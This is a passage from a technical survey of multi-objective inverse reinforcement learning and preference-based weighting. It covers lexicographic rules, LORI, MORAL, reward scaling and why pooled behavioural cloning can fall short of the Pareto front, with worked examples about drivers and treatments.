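$$\pi\succ\pi'\iff \mu_i(\pi)>\mu_i(\pi')\ \text{for some } i,\ \text{and}\ \mu_j(\pi)=\mu_j(\pi')\ \text{for all } j<i$$

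Skalse and Abate also define a worst-off-first rule and two threshold rules. The table applies all four to the treatments.

| Rule | Formula | Best of the three treatments | Best if the doctor can randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, effectiveness first | as above | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Worst-off first | maximise minᵢ μᵢ(π) | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Count thresholds met, each set at 3 | maximise the number of *i* with μᵢ(π) ≥ *c*ᵢ | (4, 4) | any policy with at least 3 on both |
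| Effectiveness of at least 3, then comfort | maximise μ₂(π) among policies with μ₁(π) ≥ *c*; if none reaches *c*, maximise μ₁(π) | (4, 4) | (3, 7) |

The threshold in the last rule is much like the hard limits that constraint inference is used to find, except that the rule still ranks policies that miss the threshold.

Taken literally, strict priority means that a driver who puts safety first would accept an hour's delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of a crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this extreme trade-off to a violation of the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if someone prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, some gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. Preferences violate it if any chance of some bad outcome, however small, outweighs every possible gain. Melvin Hausner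 showed in 1954 that someone whose preferences satisfy the other axioms but not continuity still acts as if maximising expected utility, but the utility is a vector, compared one entry at a time.

Hausner's theorem also shows how much preferences can reveal about strictly ordered objectives. Preferences determine the first objective up to its units and an additive constant, and the second up to its units, an additive constant and any added multiple of the first. For example, if safety comes first, a second objective of "time" gives the same choices as "time plus five times safety", since the second objective matters only when safety is equal. Behaviour reveals far less about the objectives in one person's weighted sum, because the sum looks like a single objective.

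Worst-off-first rules need more information than IRL usually provides. Suppose the learner's estimate of comfort is 7 points too high for every treatment. The vectors become (10, 7), (0, 17) and (4, 11), and the worst-off-first choice moves from the third treatment to the first. This error wouldn't change the choice under a weighted sum, and demonstrations often can't reveal it. Potential-based shaping can shift values in this way. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that shaping may not be harmless under a non-linear rule, and suggests treating the shaping reward as a separate objective. Worst-off-first also requires a common unit, since doubling one objective can change which is smaller, whereas strict priority needs neither a common unit nor a common zero.

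Planning under these rules is also harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for ordered objectives were heuristics without guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal state. These methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, but the equation does not apply to ordered objectives. This difficulty hinders IRL methods that replan for every candidate reward.

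### Methods that infer a rule

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, make strict priority less extreme by ignoring small differences. Their method, LORI, learns from pairs of alternatives and a record of which one people preferred. For each objective *i*, the probability that *x* is significantly better than *x′* is

$$P_i(x\succ x')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x)-r_i(x')-\varepsilon_i\right)}}$$

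Here ε*ᵢ* is the difference needed to count as significant, and α*ᵢ* measures how consistently people notice it. The probability of no significant difference, *P*ᵢ(*x* ≡ *x′*), is what remains after subtracting the probabilities that *x* is significantly better and significantly worse. An objective decides the comparison only if no higher-priority objective has already done so:

$$P(x\succ x')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_i(x\succ x')\prod_{j<i}P_j(x\equiv x')$$

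LORI adjusts the rewards, margins and order together to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The margins allow circular preferences, which no single reward can reproduce. Suppose someone consistently applies the rule, with a margin of 1 on each objective, to three alternatives with rewards of (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2). The first alternative beats the second because they differ by only 0.6 on the main objective and the first is better on the other. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first because it is 1.2 better on the main objective, which is more than the margin.

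In a simulation of chemotherapy, clinicians wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above five and, once that was achieved, to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 pairwise comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted new preferences correctly 92.4% of the time, against 89.1% for a single-reward method trained on the same comparisons. A policy trained on LORI's rewards was preferred to the clinicians' own in 71.5% of comparisons, against 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy. These figures are averages over five runs, and LORI's results varied considerably between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

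Hüyük and colleagues also analysed real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States. They treated each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. The two candidate objectives were need, based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days of life the organ would provide.

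The single-reward method weighted need at 0.0137 per day and benefit at 0.0086, so about 104 extra days of benefit would outweigh a 65-day gap in need. LORI's main reward depended almost entirely on need, and its second almost entirely on benefit. Its margin on the main reward corresponds to a gap in need of about 64 days, and beyond 65 days almost no amount of benefit could compensate. This fits how the system works, since it offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline one to wait for a better match. The inferred order may therefore describe the procedure better than it describes any clinician's values.

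These are choices between listed alternatives. Methods for inferring a non-linear rule from sequences of actions are less developed. *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023) assumes an expert who maximises a weighted sum, for example when scheduling shifts to balance holiday requests against workload. Its theorem is for "multi-objective optimizations with lexicographic order", which is easy to misread as a non-linear rule, but the lexicographic order only breaks ties between equally good solutions.

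The theorem is that if the learner's solutions match the expert's on average across all the recorded problems, they match in every one. Under the expert's weights, the expert's solution is at least as good as the learner's in each problem. When the averages are equal, the expert's total advantage is zero, so the advantage must be zero in each problem. The same argument works with the learner's weights. Both solutions are therefore optimal under both sets of weights in each problem, and a shared tie-breaking rule picks the same one. The theorem guarantees imitation, but it doesn't show that the learner's weights are right or provide a way to infer strict priorities.

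Lazzati and Metelli infer a non-linear rule from demonstrations, but for one known reward. Their demonstrator cares about some increasing function *U* of the total reward, and the shape of *U* describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. In their example, people who already have €1,000 might gamble on winning €150 or nothing, while people with nothing take a certain €50. Like a reward, *U* is usually only partly identifiable, and demonstrations from several environments help narrow it down. If the outcome of every action is certain, *U* has no effect on behaviour, because the largest total is best under any increasing function. With several objectives, even choices between certain outcomes can be informative. For example, the doctor's choice of (4, 4) ruled out every non-negative weighted sum without any gamble.

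Some people may have no complete rule for combining objectives. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable, as well as better, worse or equal. An answer of "incomparable" suggests that the objectives conflict, and their model makes it more likely when the differences between the two trajectories vary more from one objective to another. The model learns a reward vector from people's answers without assuming any weights, but it is harder to fit. They prove that no model with the behaviour they require can have a convex loss, so the search may end in a local optimum. Demonstrations can't show that two options are incomparable, because a demonstrator, such as a driver at a junction, has to choose one.

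None of these methods starts from demonstrations and recovers both several unknown objectives and a non-linear rule for combining them.

### What a single reward can express

Most IRL methods look for one Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prove exactly when such a reward can stand in for several objectives. If a single reward *R* ranks all policies in the same order as a rule based on the objectives' expected totals, then a weighted sum of the objectives also gives that order:

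$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

The proof represents each policy by a list *m*(π) of how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Each objective's expected total is a linear function of this list, and so is the total of *R*. Two policies that earn the same on every objective must tie under the rule, so they must also tie under *R*. From a list inside the region of possible lists, one can move a short distance in any direction that the environment permits. Any such move that leaves all the objectives' totals unchanged must also leave *R*'s total unchanged, so *R*'s total must be a weighted sum of the objectives' totals.

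A single reward therefore can't express any of the four rules in the table, apart from degenerate cases such as objectives that always agree. For example, worst-off-first ranks the coin toss above both of the first two treatments. A single reward can't do this because it gives the coin toss the average of their scores.

Making one deterministic policy optimal is easier than ranking every policy, and a single reward can always do it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a reward of +1 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other. A flexible enough IRL method can therefore fit any demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, whatever rule they use to combine objectives. A perfect fit isn't evidence that the demonstrator uses a weighted sum, and the fitted reward may give wrong predictions when the options change.

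### The dispute over scalar rewards

These results bear on a wider argument about whether a scalar reward (a single number at each step) is enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities could arise from maximising reward. They say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They also prefer one general method over separate methods for multiple objectives or risk, arguing that solving the general problem also solves the special cases.

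Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward, one with a single entry. They object that weighted sums miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. An agent that receives separate rewards can also learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing, and so adapt quickly when priorities change. They add that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, that work on different timescales. This argument seems weaker, because an animal with several signals in its brain could still make choices that a single reward would predict.

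Both sides have a point, partly because they are discussing different claims. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximising a scalar reward. Theirs is about the abilities that would emerge from maximising one such reward, so a goal that no scalar can express doesn't refute it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives conditions on preferences under which the older hypothesis holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that accepting the older hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

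Whether a reward can express risk aversion depends on what information the reward can use. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can replace every possible trajectory's total with a curved function of that total, as risk aversion would require. But Silver and colleagues allow the environment's outputs to depend on the whole history. A reward given at the end of an episode can then equal *u*(**G**), so a scalar can represent a rule that applies to single outcomes. Even a reward based on the whole history can't express a preference for the coin toss over each of the two treatments it chooses between, or treat an outcome as one that no finite gain could outweigh.

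Vamplew and colleagues' position is more useful for inference. An engineer who knows the combination rule can sometimes build it into a scalar reward, but a learner observing a demonstrator has to infer the rule. If the learner fits a scalar reward from the start, it assumes part of what it should infer.

### Choices that would reveal the rule

The most informative evidence comes from observing the same person choose as the options change. Suppose a commuter has to reach work within 2.0 units of time and otherwise wants to save fuel. The returns for time and fuel are (−1.8, −2.0) on the city route, (−2.1, −1.2) on the motorway and (−1.9, −1.65) on the country road. The commuter takes the country road, because the motorway is too slow and the city route uses more fuel. A weighted sum can explain this choice if the weight on time is between 2.25 and 3.5 times the weight on fuel.

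Now resurfacing cuts the motorway's fuel use, changing its returns to (−2.1, −0.5). The commuter stays on the country road because the motorway still takes too long. This second choice requires a ratio above 5.75, but the first requires one below 3.5, so no fixed weights fit both. A learner that allows for mistakes would settle on compromise weights instead of reporting a contradiction. It would make those weights small overall, so the commuter would look careless. If the learner fitted the two periods separately, the commuter's priorities would seem to have changed when only the motorway had. Either pattern is a reason to try other rules for combining the objectives.

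A missing objective, such as avoiding a toll on the motorway, could cause the same misfit. One could test this by reducing the motorway's time from just over 2.0 to just under it. A commuter with a deadline would switch to the motorway at that point, whereas a commuter avoiding a toll would have no particular reason to switch at 2.0.

Choices in the middle of a trip can also reveal a rule that applies to single outcomes. A commuter with a deadline might take the faster road from the bridge when running late and the more economical one when early. A weighted sum of Markovian rewards predicts the same preference at the bridge in both cases. The learner can therefore test for such a rule by comparing choices at the same junction after fast and slow starts, if traffic and other conditions are similar.

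Deliberate randomising suggests a rule about expected totals. Suppose a doctor divides patients between the first two treatments to make the smaller expected total as large as possible. If the first treatment improves from (10, 0) to (11, 0), the doctor gives it to 10 patients in 21 (48%) instead of half, because that split balances the two totals. In the maximum-entropy model with non-negative weights, improving an option never makes it less likely, so repeatedly seeing an improved option chosen less often would count against a weighted sum.

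These tests work best with options that differ a lot. For small changes, a smooth rule behaves almost exactly like a weighted sum, with weights proportional to its slopes:

$$w_i\propto\frac{\partial u}{\partial \mu_i}$$

The weights that IRL finds may then be a good local exchange rate even if a weighted sum is the wrong rule. In the liver data, LORI traded benefit against need at a nearly constant rate for need gaps of less than 60 days. Data from only such patients would have given little reason to reject a weighted sum, and a learner trained on them might have predicted that enough benefit could outweigh a gap of 100 days.

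## Asking people to settle the trade-off between learned objectives

The two people who share a car sometimes travel together. Suppose a learner has recovered a reward for each of them from their solo trips and now has to choose a route for both. Each reward describes how one person trades time against fuel. The solo trips don't show how much each person's wishes should count on a shared trip, because neither driver had to weigh the other's wishes against their own.

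*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, an early method for asking a person to settle the trade-off. It learns a reward from each demonstrator, then shows a person pairs of trajectories and asks which they prefer, to work out how to weight those rewards. Each objective here is one demonstrator's whole reward, so the weights describe how much each demonstrator counts.

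### From answers to weights

MORAL first runs adversarial IRL on each demonstrator's trajectories, which have to be labelled with who made them, and rescales the resulting rewards. The rewards then stay fixed. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which starts out uniform, and repeats four steps:

1. Average the weights over the distribution, and train a policy for a while on the rewards combined with those average weights.
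2. From the trajectories produced during training, pick the pair whose comparison looks most informative.
3. Ask a person which of the two is better.
4. Update the distribution over the weights.

The update uses Bayes' rule. With **r**(τ) as the vector of total rewards that trajectory τ earns, one per demonstrator, the Bradley-Terry model applied to the weighted totals *w*·**r**(τ) gives *P*(τ ≻ τ′ | *w*), the probability that the person prefers τ to τ′. After answers *q*₁ to *qₙ*,

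$$p(w\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(q_t\mid w)$$

Suppose trip A scores 2 points more than trip B under the hurried driver's reward and 2 points less under the thrifty driver's. If the hurried driver has weight *w* and the thrifty driver 1 − *w*, A's combined advantage is 4*w* − 2. Say the program starts with three equally likely values of *w*, and the person chooses A:

| *w* | Probability before | Chance of choosing A | Probability after |
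|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The average weight on the hurried driver rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and the next round of training uses weights of 0.58 and 0.42. Because the program trains on the average, it needs only one policy, no matter how many weights are still plausible.

### Choosing the question

Some questions give no information about the weights. For example, if A scores 2 points more than B under both rewards, the person chooses A with probability 0.88 whatever *w* is. Questions are useful when the demonstrators disagree on them. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that, for language models, pairs of responses on which the objectives conflict help learning, although some methods discard them as noise.

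MORAL scores each pair by

$$\min\Big(\mathbb E_w\big[1-P(\tau\succ\tau'\mid w)\big],\;\mathbb E_w\big[1-P(\tau'\succ\tau\mid w)\big]\Big)$$

This rule is called volume removal because each term measures how much of the distribution over weights one of the answers would remove. The two terms add up to one, so the score reaches its maximum of one half whenever the program assigns both answers the same probability.

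But two identical trajectories also make both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that, under a closely related score, showing someone the same trajectory twice is an optimal question. Choosing questions by that score had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other question. MORAL searches among trajectories its policy produces, which are rarely identical, but its rule does not penalize pairs that a person can hardly tell apart.

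Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain:

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb E_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the program knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the choice difficult. For the three values of *w* in the example, the two rules compare like this:

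| A's advantage under the two rewards | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| +8 and −8 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0 and 0 (identical trips) | 0.50 | 0 |
| +2 and +2 | 0.12 | 0 |

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour those questions produced. These studies used weights on hand-chosen features, so they don't show how well people can answer questions about learned rewards. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines demonstrations with comparison questions, also reports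 that people found information-gain questions easier.

The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if each question carries a penalty in the same units as information gain, the program should stop once every remaining question's penalty exceeds the information it would provide.

### Two tests on grids

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simulations. In one, Emergency, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid has 75 time steps to escort six lost people, and can also use a fire extinguisher in one corner. The researchers wrote the firefighting reward by hand, giving the agent 0.1 points for each step it spends at the extinguisher. They learned the other reward from 50 demonstrations, which came from a program trained to save as many people as possible.

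Another program answered the questions, preferring the trajectory that saved more people and, if they tied, the one that spent longer at the extinguisher. This rule gives saving people strict priority, but a weighted sum can reproduce it here. A trajectory can earn at most 7.5 points from the extinguisher, so saving one person just has to be worth more than 7.5.

The researchers compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a method that fits a single reward to comparisons alone.

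| Method | Questions | People saved | Time steps at extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single reward from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL consistently saved everyone after 10 questions, but needed 25 to make good use of the remaining time. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because the other method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward and had to learn both goals from answers. Still, the result shows that a few answers are enough when only the weights must be learned.

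In Delivery, a harder task, the agent has 50 steps on a 16 × 16 grid to deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 tiles. The grid also has eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. The researchers again wrote the delivery reward by hand. One set of demonstrations came from a program that helped people and another from a program that cleaned tiles. Both programs avoided the vases.

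For each run, the answering program had a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3:1:1, and answered each question by choosing the trajectory whose mix was closer to it. The researchers tried every ratio made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with 25 questions per run. Most of the learned policies came very close to the target ratio, and few were worse than another learned policy on all three goals.

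These answers are an odd substitute for a person's because they depend only on the ratio between the goals. With a target of 3:1:1, the program chooses three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned over six deliveries, two people helped and three tiles cleaned, although the second outcome is better on every goal. The researchers also measured success by closeness to the target ratio. The Delivery results therefore show that MORAL can follow a requested ratio, but they are weaker evidence about whether people would get the outcomes they value most.

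MORAL's questions kept reducing the error as more were answered, while randomly chosen questions gave worse results with 50 answers than with 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones increased the error sharply. Even with 30% random answers, MORAL's questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

### How the combined policy treats a conflict

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about what the combined policy does when demonstrators disagree. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution *q* is from another, *p*:

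$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

It is zero when the two are the same, and large when *q* often produces trajectories that are rare under *p*. Let *pᵢ* be the distribution over trajectories that maximum-entropy IRL assigns to demonstrator *i*. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the policy that maximises the weighted reward plus entropy is

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_\pi\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,p_i\big)$$

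The proof is short. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus a constant, plus terms for chance events that cancel out. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\log Z_i$$

where *Zᵢ* is the constant that makes demonstrator *i*'s probabilities add up to one. In the weighted sum of these divergences, the log π terms combine into a single copy, because the weights sum to one, and the rewards combine into the weighted reward. The *Zᵢ* don't depend on the policy. Minimising the sum is therefore the same as maximising the weighted reward plus entropy.

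If actions have certain outcomes, the solution is a weighted geometric mean of the demonstrators' distributions:

$$\pi^*(\tau)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i}$$

Suppose the hurried driver takes the city route, the motorway and the country road with probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the thrifty driver with probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). With equal weights, multiplying the two probabilities for each route and taking the square root gives 0.245, 0.245 and 0.3. These add up to 0.79, and dividing each by 0.79 gives the last column of the table.

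| Route | Hurried driver | Thrifty driver | Average of the two | MORAL's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Motorway | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Country road | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The average describes a policy that tosses a coin before each trip to choose which driver to imitate. It makes the country road the least likely route. Under the theorem, the country road becomes the most likely route, because both drivers tolerate it, while one driver or the other usually avoids each of the other routes. If the hurried driver's weight rises to 0.8, the probabilities become 0.49, 0.17 and 0.35, and the city route becomes the most likely.

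The same reasoning explains a surprising result in Delivery. Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward, leaving only the two rewards learned from demonstrations, and had the answering program always favour the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. If both demonstrators rarely do something, the geometric mean of their probabilities of doing it is low at any weights, so no answers can make it common. This protection depends on every reward in the mixture. In the main experiment, the hand-written delivery reward ignored vases, and the agent broke more of them as deliveries gained weight.

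The theorem fits the experiments only loosely. It uses an entropy coefficient of 1, but the researchers used 0.25, which makes the policy put more probability on the best option. In the three-route example, that would raise the country road's share from 38% to 53%. They also rescaled the rewards, which changes the distributions *pᵢ* so that they no longer describe how consistently each demonstrator behaved.

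### How reward scale affects influence

MORAL has to rescale because adversarial IRL can return rewards of very different sizes. If the differences between trips A and B were 20 points instead of 2, a single choice of A would make *w* = 0.25 about 11,000 times less likely than *w* = 0.5. One mistaken answer could then rule out the right weights almost for good. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each reward by the size of the return that the demonstrator's imitation policy earns under it:

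$$\bar r_i(s,a)=\frac{r_i(s,a)}{|J_i|},\qquad J_i=\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This keeps the numbers manageable, but it does not put the demonstrators on a common scale. Suppose a driver always takes the city route, which scores 10, while the motorway scores 8. Dividing both scores by 10 leaves a gap of 0.2. Subtracting 8 from both scores first does not change the driver's behaviour, but the scores become 2 and 0, and dividing by 2 leaves a gap of 1. The arbitrary choice of zero has increased the driver's influence fivefold.

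With adversarial IRL, the rescaling may favour more predictable demonstrators. If training succeeds perfectly, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, which makes the learned reward equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. The return *Jᵢ* is then minus the entropy of the demonstrator's choices (discounted if γ is below 1), so a more predictable demonstrator has a smaller divisor.

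One driver chooses among three routes with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and another with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The gap between the best and worst route is 4.6 points for the first driver and 1.8 for the second. Dividing each gap by the entropy of that driver's choices, 0.11 and 0.90, gives about 41 and 2. At equal weights, the first, more predictable driver would have about 20 times as much influence, without necessarily caring more about the route. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, so the effect may be smaller.

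A person's answers can correct for differences in scale between the learned objectives. If the policy favours one driver too much, the person can keep choosing trips that suit the other, and the weights will shift. Scale matters most when there are few answers, or when someone sets the weights by hand and assumes that a 50:50 split gives both drivers equal consideration.

### Rewards that stay fixed

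MORAL learns its rewards once, from demonstrations, and then trains a new policy on them. Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they retrained agents on rewards from adversarial IRL. They suspect that such rewards are reliable only in the situations that came up during reward learning.

Later tests support this. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared MORAL with LEMUR, which learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons and keeps collecting comparisons as the policy changes. On a simulated one-legged hopper, MORAL's returns peaked midway through training and then fell steadily, which Adikari and colleagues attribute to its fixed rewards. Their overall scores exaggerate LEMUR's advantage, because LEMUR trained several policies and each teacher's score came from the one that suited that teacher best, while MORAL had to satisfy both teachers with a single policy.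 But that difference doesn't explain why MORAL's returns fell.

LEMUR needs many more answers than MORAL because it has to learn whole reward functions. Its standard setting uses 3,900 comparisons per teacher, although 260 gave adequate results in one task. Choosing questions the program was uncertain about helped only slightly, and showing longer stretches of behaviour helped more. Choosing questions carefully mattered much more for MORAL, which had to find only two or three weights from a few dozen answers.

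### How many answers are enough

When *w* is near 0.5, asking the question about trips A and B *N* times gives an estimate of *w* with a standard error of about 0.5/√*N*. The standard error is about 0.10 after 25 answers and 0.05 after 100, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, state a general bound of this kind. For *d* objectives, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of comparisons needed is

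$$N=O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

They present this as what is needed to recover unknown reward vectors from comparisons, but the proof covers an easier problem. It uses logistic regression on the differences between the trajectories' return vectors, which nobody can calculate without already knowing the rewards. Their algorithm also takes the reward function as an input. The result therefore applies to finding weights on known objectives, as in MORAL's second stage, and leaves out the errors that MORAL's learned rewards would add.

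The steps of the proof also give a weaker bound than the stated 1/ε². Cherukuri and Lala show that estimating the regression's loss to within ε′ takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε′². The error in the weights is then proportional to √ε′, so an error of ε requires ε′ to be about ε², and the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The stated rate may well be right, since standard theory for logistic regression gives 1/ε² under suitable conditions.

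The main test was a simulated thermostat that trades energy use against comfort, with the reward vectors given. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method's average estimate was 0.23 and 0.77. In a separate comparison, plain logistic regression was almost as accurate, with a total error of 0.139 against 0.136 for the more elaborate method. The main benefit of the more elaborate method was that it produced a range of policies instead of just one.

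Drago and colleagues, whose model allows the answer "incomparable", also study what can be learned from comparisons when only the features the objectives depend on are known. They prove that sufficiently varied comparisons determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit people's answers equally well. In the model, the answers depend only on the sum of the differences between two trajectories and on how spread out those differences are. Differences of (2, 0, −2) and (1.15, 1.15, −2.31) have the same sum and spread, and rotating all the objectives together can turn one into the other. This is another form of the mixing problem that arises with demonstrations. MORAL avoids it by treating each demonstrator's reward as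 an objective, so the labels on the demonstrations determine the objectives.

### Whose answers count

MORAL needs one person to answer the questions, and the weights it learns reflect that person's preferences. If the hurried driver answers, the program will learn to give the thrifty driver's reward little or no weight. The thrifty driver's demonstrations still define that reward, but the method doesn't require the policy to take it into account. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods can't decide by themselves which values an agent should have.

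If both drivers answer, the program can become more and more certain of a weight that neither driver holds. Suppose one answers as if *w* were 0.75 and the other as if it were 0.25, and they take turns comparing trips A and B. Between them they choose A half the time, so the distribution narrows around 0.5. A driver who understood the method could also pull the weight further than honest answers would by always choosing the faster trip.

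Disagreement may also make it harder to choose good questions. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the methods tested on crowd-sourced answers did better with carefully chosen questions than with random ones. The paper suggests the crowd's preferences may have been too varied for a model of a single person.

LEMUR, by Adikari and colleagues, trains policies for several different weightings of the teachers, and the people affected choose among them. In a small trial with human answers, two of the researchers acted as teachers, one wanting a simulated robot to run fast and the other wanting it to move calmly. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, and the program learned a gait between the two. People who must share one car or robot still have to agree on a policy, but they can see what each one does.

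A fixed rule could replace the questions. Adikari and colleagues also tried one that gives the worst-off teacher twice the weight of the next worst-off. But like any rule that puts the worst-off first, it requires rewards measured on a common scale, and the teachers' rewards are not. Whoever chooses the rule also decides whose priorities count before anyone has answered a question.

The choice of demonstrators also limits the outcome. If a passenger who gets carsick never drives, the mixture contains no reward for smooth roads. The passenger could answer every question and still be unable to ask for a smoother route, unless one of the drivers' rewards happens to favour it.

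## From a few demonstrators to a full range of trade-offs

MORAL produces one policy for one set of weights. A car maker with thousands of customers would want a policy for every way of trading time against fuel, but might have recordings of only a few drivers. Pooling those recordings and imitating them is the easiest approach, but it can produce a policy that suits nobody.

### Why pooled imitation fails

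Behavioural cloning copies actions without inferring any reward. In each state, it gives every action the probability with which the demonstrators took it there. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that even when every demonstrator is Pareto-optimal and the data are unlimited, cloning the pooled recordings can produce a policy that some other policy beats on every objective by at least

$$\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$$

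Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), and the clone misses a third of it.

The proof uses only one state and three actions, which earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5/6, 5/6) at each step. One demonstrator always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Both are Pareto-optimal, since any change of action would lower their reward on the objective they favour. With equal amounts of data from each, the clone takes each of their actions half the time and averages ½ on both objectives. The third action would earn 5/6 on both, but the clone never takes it because neither demonstrator did.

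The two people who share a car have the same problem once the country road is open. The hurried driver still takes the city route, with returns of (−1.8, −2.0) for time and fuel, and the thrifty driver takes the motorway, with (−2.1, −1.2). A clone of their pooled trips averages (−1.95, −1.60). The country road has returns of (−1.9, −1.65). Taking it on four trips out of five and the motorway on the fifth would average (−1.94, −1.56), which is better than the clone on both time and fuel.

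The clone can do even worse when a trip involves many choices, because it chooses afresh in every state. Suppose one driver goes clockwise round a ring road to a car park and another goes anticlockwise to a different one. Tossing a coin before each trip would get the car to one of them. The clone in effect tosses a coin at every junction, so it may drive back and forth between the car parks. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found a similar problem in Deep Sea Treasure when they cloned pooled data from an expert who wanted the most valuable treasure and one who wanted to finish quickly. The clone acted at random wherever the two experts disagreed. The closest Pareto-optimal policy acted at random in just one state, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

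### How neighbouring optimal policies differ

On the polytope of return vectors, the Pareto front is the part of the surface that faces towards higher returns. Two Pareto-optimal policies are neighbours if an edge joins them, so for some weights they are equally good and no other policy is better. The country road is a neighbour of both the city route and the motorway. The city route and the motorway are not neighbours of each other, because the country road is better than both at the only ratio of weights where they tie.

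Pooling demonstrations from neighbouring demonstrators is harmless. They are both optimal under some shared set of weights, and under those weights every action either takes is optimal. Any mixture of their actions is therefore optimal too, even if the clone chooses afresh in each state. Pooling can do harm when no single set of weights makes all the demonstrators optimal, because their mixture can then fall inside the polytope.

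The same reasoning proves what Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call the Pareto path theorem. If two neighbouring deterministic policies differ in *k* states, you can turn one into the other by changing the action in one state at a time, and every policy along the way is Pareto-optimal. An earlier theorem, that neighbours differ in exactly one state, assumed that no two policies have the same return vector. That assumption fails in Deep Sea Treasure, where some neighbours differ in more than one state.

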